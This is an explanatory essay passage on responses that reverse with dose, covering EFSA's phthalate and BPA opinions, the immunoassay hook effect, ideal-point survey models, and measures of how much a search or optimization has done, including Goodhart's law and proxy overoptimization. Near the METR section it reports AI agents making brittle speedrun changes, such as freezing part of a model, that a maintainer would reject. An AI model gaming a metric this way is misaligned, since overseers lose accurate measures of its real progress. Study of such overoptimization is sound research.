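The committee proposed feedback as an explanation. When DEHP reduces testosterone, the pituitary gland stimulates the testes, and the cells that make testosterone multiply. If a low dose leaves 50% more cells, each working at 80% of its normal rate, total output is 1.5 × 0.8, or 120% of normal. If a high dose leaves the same increased number of cells, each working at 40%, output is 60% of normal. This feedback doesn't operate in male rats before birth, and their testosterone falls steadily as the dose of DEHP rises. EFSA's existing limit is based on reproductive harm linked to that fall. The committee called the change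 of direction in the response after birth biologically plausible, but did not settle whether the rise in testosterone is harmful.

### Must anyone know why the curve turns?

In a letter, *EFSA Scientific Committee Opinion on biological plausibility of non-monotonic dose responses* (2021), the Food Packaging Forum, a charity based in Zürich, objected that EFSA's draft opinion required a known mechanism before assessors could accept a turning response, although they routinely accept steadily rising responses without one. It quoted the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who wrote in 1965 that what is plausible "depends upon the biological knowledge of the day". The Endocrine Society, in *ES Comments on EFSA Draft NMDR Opinion* (2021), warned that the draft's criteria would make it harder for regulators to protect health.

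According to EFSA (2021), after 25 interested parties commented, the committee replaced "biological plausibility" in the title with "impact" and changed "no indications" of a turning response to BPA to "no clear indications". The main objection still applies, because the committee says in the final version that judging whether a turn in a whole-animal effect is plausible requires understanding the mechanism.

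The Forum is right that researchers can establish that a curve turns without knowing the mechanism. A rise and a fall that are both too large to be chance are enough, as they are for search. A turn needs stronger statistical evidence than a steady rise because it can depend on a single dose group, but researchers can get that evidence by repeating the experiment with more doses near the turn. Knowing the mechanism helps more with predicting the effects of untested doses, or with judging whether an early change, such as a rise in a hormone, leads to harm.

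EFSA has since cut its tolerable daily intake for BPA to less than a nanogram per kilogram of body weight. In Endocrine News' report *Endocrine Society Experts Applaud Proposed EU Limits on BPA in Food*, a spokesperson for the society cites harm from extremely low exposures. A chemical can cause harm at very low doses without a turning response, so the cut isn't evidence that EFSA changed its approach to turning responses. EFSA was still re-evaluating phthalates, the group of chemicals that includes DEHP, in June 2026, according to its minutes (EFSA, 2026). In *FPF comments on U.S. FDA's post-market assessment process for chemicals in food* (2025), the Food Packaging Forum was still urging US regulators to recognise turning responses.

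### When too much hormone gives a low reading

A sandwich immunoassay measures a hormone or another protein in blood with two antibodies. One is fixed to a surface and captures the hormone. The other carries a label and attaches to a different part of the same molecule. Washing removes whatever the surface hasn't captured, and the test measures the label that remains, so each "sandwich" of two antibodies and a hormone molecule adds to the signal.

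When there is far too much hormone, the fixed antibodies fill up with some hormone molecules and the labelled antibodies with others, so few sandwiches form (Braunstein, 2022, *Spurious Serum Hormone Immunoassay Results*). The signal falls, and the test reports a falsely low level. This is called the hook effect, after the shape of the curve. It mainly affects tests for substances that certain tumours release in huge amounts, such as the hormone prolactin.

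A simplified model shows why dilution helps. Suppose a test contains 100 fixed and 100 labelled antibodies, and each binds one hormone molecule. With up to 100 hormone molecules, every molecule forms a sandwich. With h molecules, where h is more than 100, each set of antibodies binds 100 of them at random, so the average number of sandwiches is 100 × 100/h. The table shows the estimated number of molecules in the original sample, which is the signal multiplied by the dilution factor.

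| True number | Undiluted | Diluted 10 times | Diluted 100 times | Diluted 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Undiluted, samples with 50 and 200 molecules look the same, and the one with 10,000 looks almost empty. Diluting ten times separates the first two but still puts the third below the second. A sample has reached the range where its signal can be trusted only when further dilution stops changing the estimate. An estimate that rises with dilution isn't enough to identify the hook effect, because stray antibodies in a patient's blood can cause the same rise, as Braunstein notes.

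The additive scale behind the test is the amount of hormone in a fixed volume. Concentrations don't add when samples mix, since two equal samples at 100 micrograms per litre still have 100 micrograms per litre when poured together. Positivity and monotonicity would both fail if we ranked amounts by undiluted signal, but both hold if we rank them by the signal after enough dilution.

*Upfront dilution of ferritin samples to reduce hook effect* (Wu and Hayden, 2017) reports this problem at a New York hospital, in a test for ferritin, a protein that stores iron. The test could report values of up to 1,650 micrograms per litre. Two samples had true concentrations of 86,028 and 126,050, but undiluted they gave readings of 1,495 and 1,020. The sample with more ferritin gave the lower reading, and because both readings fell within the reportable range, the machine gave no warning. Clinicians suspected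 an error and asked for a retest. After fivefold dilution, both samples read above the new upper limit of 8,250, which prompted further dilution.

These figures fit the simplified model surprisingly well. The model predicts that, beyond the peak, the true concentration times the reading stays constant, and for both samples the product is about 128.6 million. At that value, false readings within the reportable range should begin at about 78,000 micrograms per litre, close to the 80,000 below which the manufacturer reports no hook effect. With fivefold dilution, such readings should begin at about 390,000. Two samples aren't enough to establish the rule, and Wu and Hayden had none concentrated enough to test the 390,000 limit.

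The hospital now dilutes every ferritin sample fivefold before testing. This raises the lowest measurable concentration from 0.5 to 2.5 micrograms per litre, which Wu and Hayden consider unlikely to matter clinically. The number of samples that staff had to dilute and retest fell from 37 in one month to 4 in another, out of just over a thousand each time.

A fixed dilution only moves the hook to a higher concentration, so someone must still notice when a reading doesn't fit the patient's condition. In *Macrohormones in endocrinology*, Bronisławska, Cyran-Stańczak and colleagues (2026) stress that recognising the effect depends on close communication between clinician and laboratory.

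### Agreement as closeness

Some survey statements draw disagreement from both ends of a political spectrum. One example is a statement that undocumented immigrants in the United States should be allowed to stay legally if they meet requirements such as learning English and paying a significant fine. People with strict views may object to legal status, while people with permissive views may object to the requirements. Agreement is then highest among people whose views fall in between.

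Ideal-point models, which go back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work in the 1920s, place people and statements on the same line. The closer a person is to a statement, the more they agree with it. Low agreement shows that a person is far from the statement but doesn't show which side they are on, and a second statement can settle that. Suppose that agreement falls with squared distance, and that a moderate statement is at 0 and a strict one is at 3.

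| Person's position | Squared distance from 0 | Squared distance from 3 | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 25 | −21 |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The people at −2 and 2 agree equally with the moderate statement but differ in how much they agree with the strict one. For a person at position b, the last column is b² − (b − 3)² = 6b − 9, which rises steadily with b. The difference between two responses can therefore give a steadily rising scale even when each response changes direction.

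Dominance models take the competing view that more of a trait always means more agreement, or always less. This suits ability tests, where a more able person is more likely to answer each question correctly. In the 1930s Rensis Likert made this approach practical for attitudes by adding up ratings, reversing the scores of statements from the opposite end and leaving out statements near the middle. Leaving them out keeps agreement either rising or falling steadily with the trait, much as dropping the unlit eye kept brightness additive.

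*Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* (2018) reviews the effects of choosing the wrong model. If people agree with statements close to their own position, a standard dominance analysis can find two traits where there is only one, because people in the middle agree with mild statements from both sides. If responses instead follow a dominance model, simulations showed that ideal-point scoring can produce curved relationships that don't exist. Other studies found little practical difference between the two models.

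In *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, Lei and Rodriguez (2026) compared three models on 2,621 people's answers to ten statements about immigration, including the one on legal status. They scored each model on a measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity, where higher values are better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Dominance | −38,532 |
| Ideal point, agreement falls equally on both sides | −34,715 |
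| Ideal point, agreement may fall unequally | −34,295 |

Allowing agreement to rise and then fall improved the score by about 3,800, and allowing the two sides of the peak to differ added only about 420. But the survey's design favoured this result, because most of its statements were written to draw disagreement from both extremes. Likert's method would have excluded such statements, so the comparison is weak evidence about questionnaires that follow it.

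The respondents' party affiliations provided an independent check on the models. Positions from both ideal-point models largely separated Democrats from Republicans, while positions from the dominance model seemed unrelated to party.

Statements with a turn show how far someone is from the middle but little about which side they are on. The more flexible ideal-point model gave two separate ranges of likely positions for 8.1% of respondents, while the model that required equal falls gave two for 61%. Lei and Rodriguez therefore advise against short questionnaires made up mostly of such statements. Statements that one side accepts and the other rejects, such as one about whether the US needs a wall along its whole border with Mexico, better show which side a person is on.

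### How far each scale depends on the response

Toxicologists can weigh a dose before any animal receives it, and they never ranked doses by response. The dose scale therefore remains valid when a higher dose has less effect. If the amount of search can also be measured independently of its results, its scale could remain valid when more search gives worse results.

Laboratories used to rank samples by signal, but replaced that ranking with one taken after dilution. The new ranking still measures concentration, unlike luminance, which measures a different property from brightness. It requires accurately measured volumes and a signal that rises with concentration once the sample is dilute enough. A signal that fell from the lowest concentration onwards could still rank samples in reverse, as in competitive immunoassays, but one that kept alternating between rising and falling at every level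 of dilution could not give a reliable ranking.

Psychologists who adopt an ideal-point model keep the trait, but they use agreement to rank people by how close they are to a statement instead of by their position on the trait. The trait isn't an extensive scale to begin with, because no operation combines two people's attitudes into a third. The axioms of positivity and monotonicity therefore don't apply, and the model's zero and unit are set by convention.

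Access to the trait is also the least independent of the three, because researchers usually estimate the positions of people and statements from the same answers. If they reversed the whole line, moving every person and statement from b to −b, all the distances would stay the same, so closeness alone can't show which end is strict and which is permissive. To label the ends, researchers need other information, such as the wording of the statements or the respondents' party affiliations.

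## What is left of a scale for search that ignores the true outcome?

An employer can count applicants before anyone knows how well the person hired will do the job, so the number of candidates could serve as a scale, as the mass of a dose does. If we rank searches by the number of candidates, a bad hire can't change the ranking, and positivity and monotonicity both hold for pooling. The scale then measures how much someone searched, not how good the result was.

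Researchers also measure search by the proxy score it reaches, the KL divergence between winners and the source, and bits of optimization. For best-of-n with one source and one proxy, all of these rise with n on average, so they rank searches in the same order. They differ in whether they add, and they can rank searches differently once the source, the proxy or the search method changes.

### Two searches of two

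Pooling or nesting two searches of two candidates each gives a search of four, so an additive measure must be twice as large for four candidates as for two.

| Measure | n = 2 | n = 4 | Needed at n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates, n | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| log n | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| KL divergence | 0.193 | 0.636 | 0.386 |
| Square root of KL divergence | 0.439 | 0.798 | 0.879 |
| Average proxy score, for scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 1.333 |

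Only the first two, n and log n, pass. They differ at other sizes, because n adds when searches are pooled and log n adds when they are nested. The KL divergence more than triples. Its square root, which Gao and colleagues used as the horizontal axis of their curve, less than doubles. The proxy score in this example cannot double from 0.667, because no score exceeds 1.

KL divergence is not additive under nesting because its baseline stays fixed at the original source. A second round of best-of-two again has a divergence of 0.193 when measured from the winners of the first round. The 0.636 is the divergence of both rounds together from the original source, and the second round adds more to it than the first did because it starts among good candidates.

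KL divergence does add across separate searches on unrelated prompts. Suppose someone picks the better of two answers to one prompt and the better of two answers to another. The divergence for the pair of winners is 0.193 + 0.193 = 0.386. This operation differs from pooling and nesting because neither search affects the other's winner.

A close relative of KL divergence adds under nesting. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family in which a number α sets how much weight goes to the candidates whose probability rises most. For best-of-n, the bound is

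log(nᵅ / (α(n − 1) + 1)) / (α − 1).

It approaches the KL formula as α approaches 1, and log n as α goes to infinity. In the second limit, only the largest increase in probability counts. Search makes the very best candidates n times as likely to be the result, and these factors multiply when searches are nested, so their logarithms add.

KL divergence's failure to add matters because we can't always work back from the divergence to n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual formula for the divergence is only an upper bound when a source can produce the same answer twice. Suppose the source is a fair coin and heads is the better answer. With ten flips, the formula gives 1.40, but the true divergence is 0.685, and it never exceeds log 2, or 0.693, however many flips we make. The formula is accurate when n² times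 the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. That may well be true for long written answers, but it is false for multiple choice.

The proxy score has a different weakness, which is that it satisfies positivity only when we average over many runs. In a single run, pooling a winner scoring 80 with one scoring 74 still gives 80. The proxy score's zero is also a convention, since Gao and colleagues shifted each proxy's scores so that the source averaged zero.

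### Bits of optimization

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring how small a target someone hits. Take all possible outcomes, find the share that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and calculate

bits = log₂(1 / share).

The best of 16 equally likely outcomes counts as 4 bits because 1/16 of the outcomes are at least that good, and the second best counts as 3 bits because 2/16 are. If the outcomes aren't equally likely, the share is the chance of doing at least as well without optimization.

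Averaged over many best-of-n searches and ranked by proxy score, this comes to

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / ln 2,

as long as no scores tie. That is 1.44 bits for one candidate, 2.16 for two and 3.01 for four, so bits don't add either. A single random candidate averages 1.44 bits because a lucky draw counts the same as a skilled choice. Subtracting that amount leaves 0.72 for two candidates and 1.56 for four, which is slightly more than double. In large searches, each doubling of n adds about one bit, so the measure comes close to log₂ n plus a constant.

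The formula needs a ranking of outcomes, and its result depends on which ranking is used. Suppose a search in the fake-candidate model picks a fake, which has the top proxy score and the lowest true value. Only 1% of candidates do at least as well by proxy score, so the formula gives 6.6 bits. Every candidate does at least as well by true value, so with that ranking it gives 0 bits. Someone who reports 6.6 bits of optimization without naming the ranking could be describing an excellent choice or the worst one available.

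When bits are calculated from the true ranking, the turning point returns, but at a larger number of candidates. The average true outcome in this model peaks at 0.822 with 9 and 10 candidates. The average number of bits keeps rising until 25 candidates, where it reaches 4.29 and the average outcome has fallen to 0.748. The two peaks differ because bits weight rare successes more heavily. Moving from the top 2% of outcomes to the top 1% adds a whole bit but raises the true value by only about 0.01.

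The number of bits also depends on the baseline. Hiring someone in the top 1% of the general population counts as 6.6 bits of optimization, but the same person may be only in the top half of a selective college's graduates, which counts as 1 bit. An employer who recruits from the college therefore scores much lower for hiring the same person.

Trying to repair the measure by taking account of how much better one outcome is than another can make it depend on outcomes that have no chance of occurring, which it shouldn't. Suppose we use the share of the total expected value, counted from the worst possible outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With four equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 5, achieving the 5 gives a share of 5/8, or 0.68 bits. If we add a fifth outcome worth −1,000 with probability zero, the shares of the original four become almost equal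 and the figure rises to 2.00 bits, the same as if we had ignored the values.

Another proposal counts only the smallest KL divergence from the source that would have produced at least as good an average outcome. Its advantage is that pointless changes add nothing to the total. But this measure rises and falls with the true outcome, so in the fake-candidate model it changes direction at the same point. Any measure that is higher whenever the average true outcome is higher must rank searches as the outcome does, so monotonicity fails for it too.

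Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that bits don't account for how many attempts someone made. For example, an employer who interviews two people and happens to meet the best of a thousand has achieved about 10 bits with a search of two. In reply to a similar point, Yudkowsky said that effort is a different quantity, since a problem that is easy for one kind of mind may be too hard for another. A later comment distinguishes power, which an observer can judge from results, from effort, which depends on the method and the resources each attempt uses.

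### The spending needed to reach a score

Money is another additive measure of effort. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares AI agents with people by how much each improves a result for the same budget. In a companion note on ways of measuring ability, METR writes s(x) for the score after spending x and defines the cost of a target score as the smallest spending that reaches it. In *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) do much the same for numerical optimization by counting the trials a program needs to reach a target. They argue that this count is the only available measure with a general, quantitative meaning.

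Such a measure works best when s(x) never falls. In the fake-candidate model, searches with 4 to 24 candidates reach an average true outcome of 0.75, but smaller searches and a search with 25 fall short. There is still a smallest size that reaches the target, but someone who uses a larger search to be safe may miss it. If the target is 0.9, no search size reaches it.

METR's own curves can't show such a decline, because they follow the best solution so far. The agents were trying to speed up the training of a small language model in a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. The timings are noisy, so selecting the fastest one makes the raw curves overstate progress, an effect known as the winner's curse. Two of the six models, GPT-5 and Opus-4.1, seemed to make progress until METR timed their final programs again and found no gain. For its main results, METR re-ran every apparent improvement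 at least 40 times.

Even genuine speed differed slightly from the true outcome, because the contest's maintainer would have rejected some changes as brittle, such as freezing part of the model when it was about to reach the target. METR estimates that about 60% of Opus-4.8's confirmed gain and half of GPT-5.5's would be acceptable.

METR then looks for the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress, which it calls the expenditure horizon. It puts the cost of human work at about $2,500 for each 1% of speed, which gives Opus-4.8 a horizon of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 one of $2,300. At a human cost of $10,000, the horizons would be $14,400 for Opus-4.8 and $9,400 for GPT-5.5, and at $1,000 they would be $120 and $160. METR describes the order of the models as roughly preserved, but these two switch places at the lowest human cost. Dollars can be added, but the horizon also depends on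 the curve of human progress against spending, which METR knows only roughly.

Nor does adding dollars mean that the gains add. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree, of which an agent can reach only the lowest. If λ is the share within the agent's reach, and h and a are human and agent effort, each multiplied by its speed, then

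share of apples left = λe^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h).

Suppose an agent can reach half the apples and picks 90% of those in one run, leaving 55% of the total. A person picks 45% of all the apples in a week, which also leaves 55%. If we add one agent run to each, the person and the agent together leave 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, while the two agent runs leave 50.5%. The same addition breaks the tie, so monotonicity fails for the ranking by apples picked, even though adding a search never reduces the harvest. For the same reason, two agents may not pick as many apples as two people, even when one agent picks as many as one person.

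### Searches that use different proxies

Two employers who each test ten applicants, using different tests, have done equally large searches by the number of applicants, and the KL formula gives both the value 1.40. It gives the same value to an employer who hires whichever of ten applicants has the surname latest in the alphabet, provided no names tie. All three have narrowed the field by the same amount, but that doesn't mean they have tried equally hard to find good employees.

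Combining such searches is harder than comparing them. Pooling requires a rule for choosing one winner, and if the searches use different proxies, someone has to decide which score counts. Nesting is possible, but the order can change the result. Suppose one manager always takes the applicant with the higher test score, and another, who suspects that high scorers have crammed, takes the one with the lower score. If the first manager picks from each of two pairs of applicants and the second chooses between those winners, the chosen applicant is, on average, at the 53rd percentile of test scores, compared with the 47th if the managers swap roles.

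Addition gives the same total in either order, so no additive scale can represent the ranking by average percentile. The count of candidates is four in both orders, and it doesn't reflect whether the two searches favor opposite scores. The KL divergence is also the same in both orders, at 0.136. It is lower than the 0.636 for two managers who both prefer high scores because the second choice undoes most of the first.

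Comparing different methods on the same proxy is also a problem. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model step by step. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to raise the gold score, and also far more to lower it. They concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods optimize, since some changes to a model increase it without affecting the proxy score or the gold score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still treats KL divergence as a distance that training covers, but notes that methods differ in how much of it they use.

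The two methods looked more alike when measured by proxy score, but they were not interchangeable. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. Two searches with equal scores on the same proxy can therefore have different true outcomes.

Comparisons across tasks are even more doubtful. METR has also rated AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take people. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* criticizes that measure and questions whether the difficulty of discovering the laws of electromagnetism and the difficulty of everyday work can be measured in the same unit of time. Hours and dollars always add, but two problems that take equal hours or dollars needn't be equally hard in any other respect.

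### Keeping the scale, or arguing about harm

One option is to keep the count and measure the true outcome separately. On this view, search is like a drug whose effect rises and then falls as the dose increases, and a turning point is simply a fact about the response. We can still use the count to say where that point is, as when results in the fake-candidate model peak at 9 and 10 candidates. We can also use it to estimate how much computation a search needs, compare two proxies at the same n, or fit a curve that predicts the outcome of larger searches. Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how much selection had taken place to successfully predict outcomes up to 60,000 candidates, but that measure didn't have to be additive.

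The opposing view is that the repaired scale can't settle whether more search helps or harms, which is usually why people bring up the amount of search. In the same model, searches of 4, 16 and 256 candidates have average outcomes of 0.769, 0.801 and 0.076. Each search is twice as large as the one before on the log n scale, but the first doubling raises the average outcome slightly and the second lowers it sharply. Knowing that one search is twice as large as another therefore doesn't show whether it is better until someone has measured how the outcome changes with the amount of search. There was a similar loss in photometry when it stopped measuring how bright coloured lights look, but there the new quantity had uses of its own.

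Some arguments about harm need no scale for search. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, studies a model in which a proxy leaves out some of the features that matter. Because resources are limited, maximising the proxy eventually pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. If some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point, then maximising the proxy must end in harm. Neth plots value against "optimization power", but the proof requires only a ranking of states by true value, not a unit for optimization power.

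In one of Neth's examples, happiness and beauty count equally, but the proxy measures only happiness. If we start with 3 of each, maximizing the proxy gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If we start with 2 of each, we reach the same outcome, but the total rises from 4 to 4.25. Whether the optimization does harm depends on the starting point, so we could not tell the two cases apart by measuring only how much optimization took place.

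But Neth's result concerns only the long run and doesn't show when the harm begins. Finding that point requires both a measure of the amount of search and a curve for the outcome. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule for stopping before the true reward declines. The rule prevented a decline in every test, but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

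The second view is therefore right about whether search does harm, because only the true outcome can show that. The first is right that a stopping point has to be stated in some unit. An employer can decide to stop at nine applicants because applicants can be counted, but has to base the choice of nine on how well earlier hires did the job.
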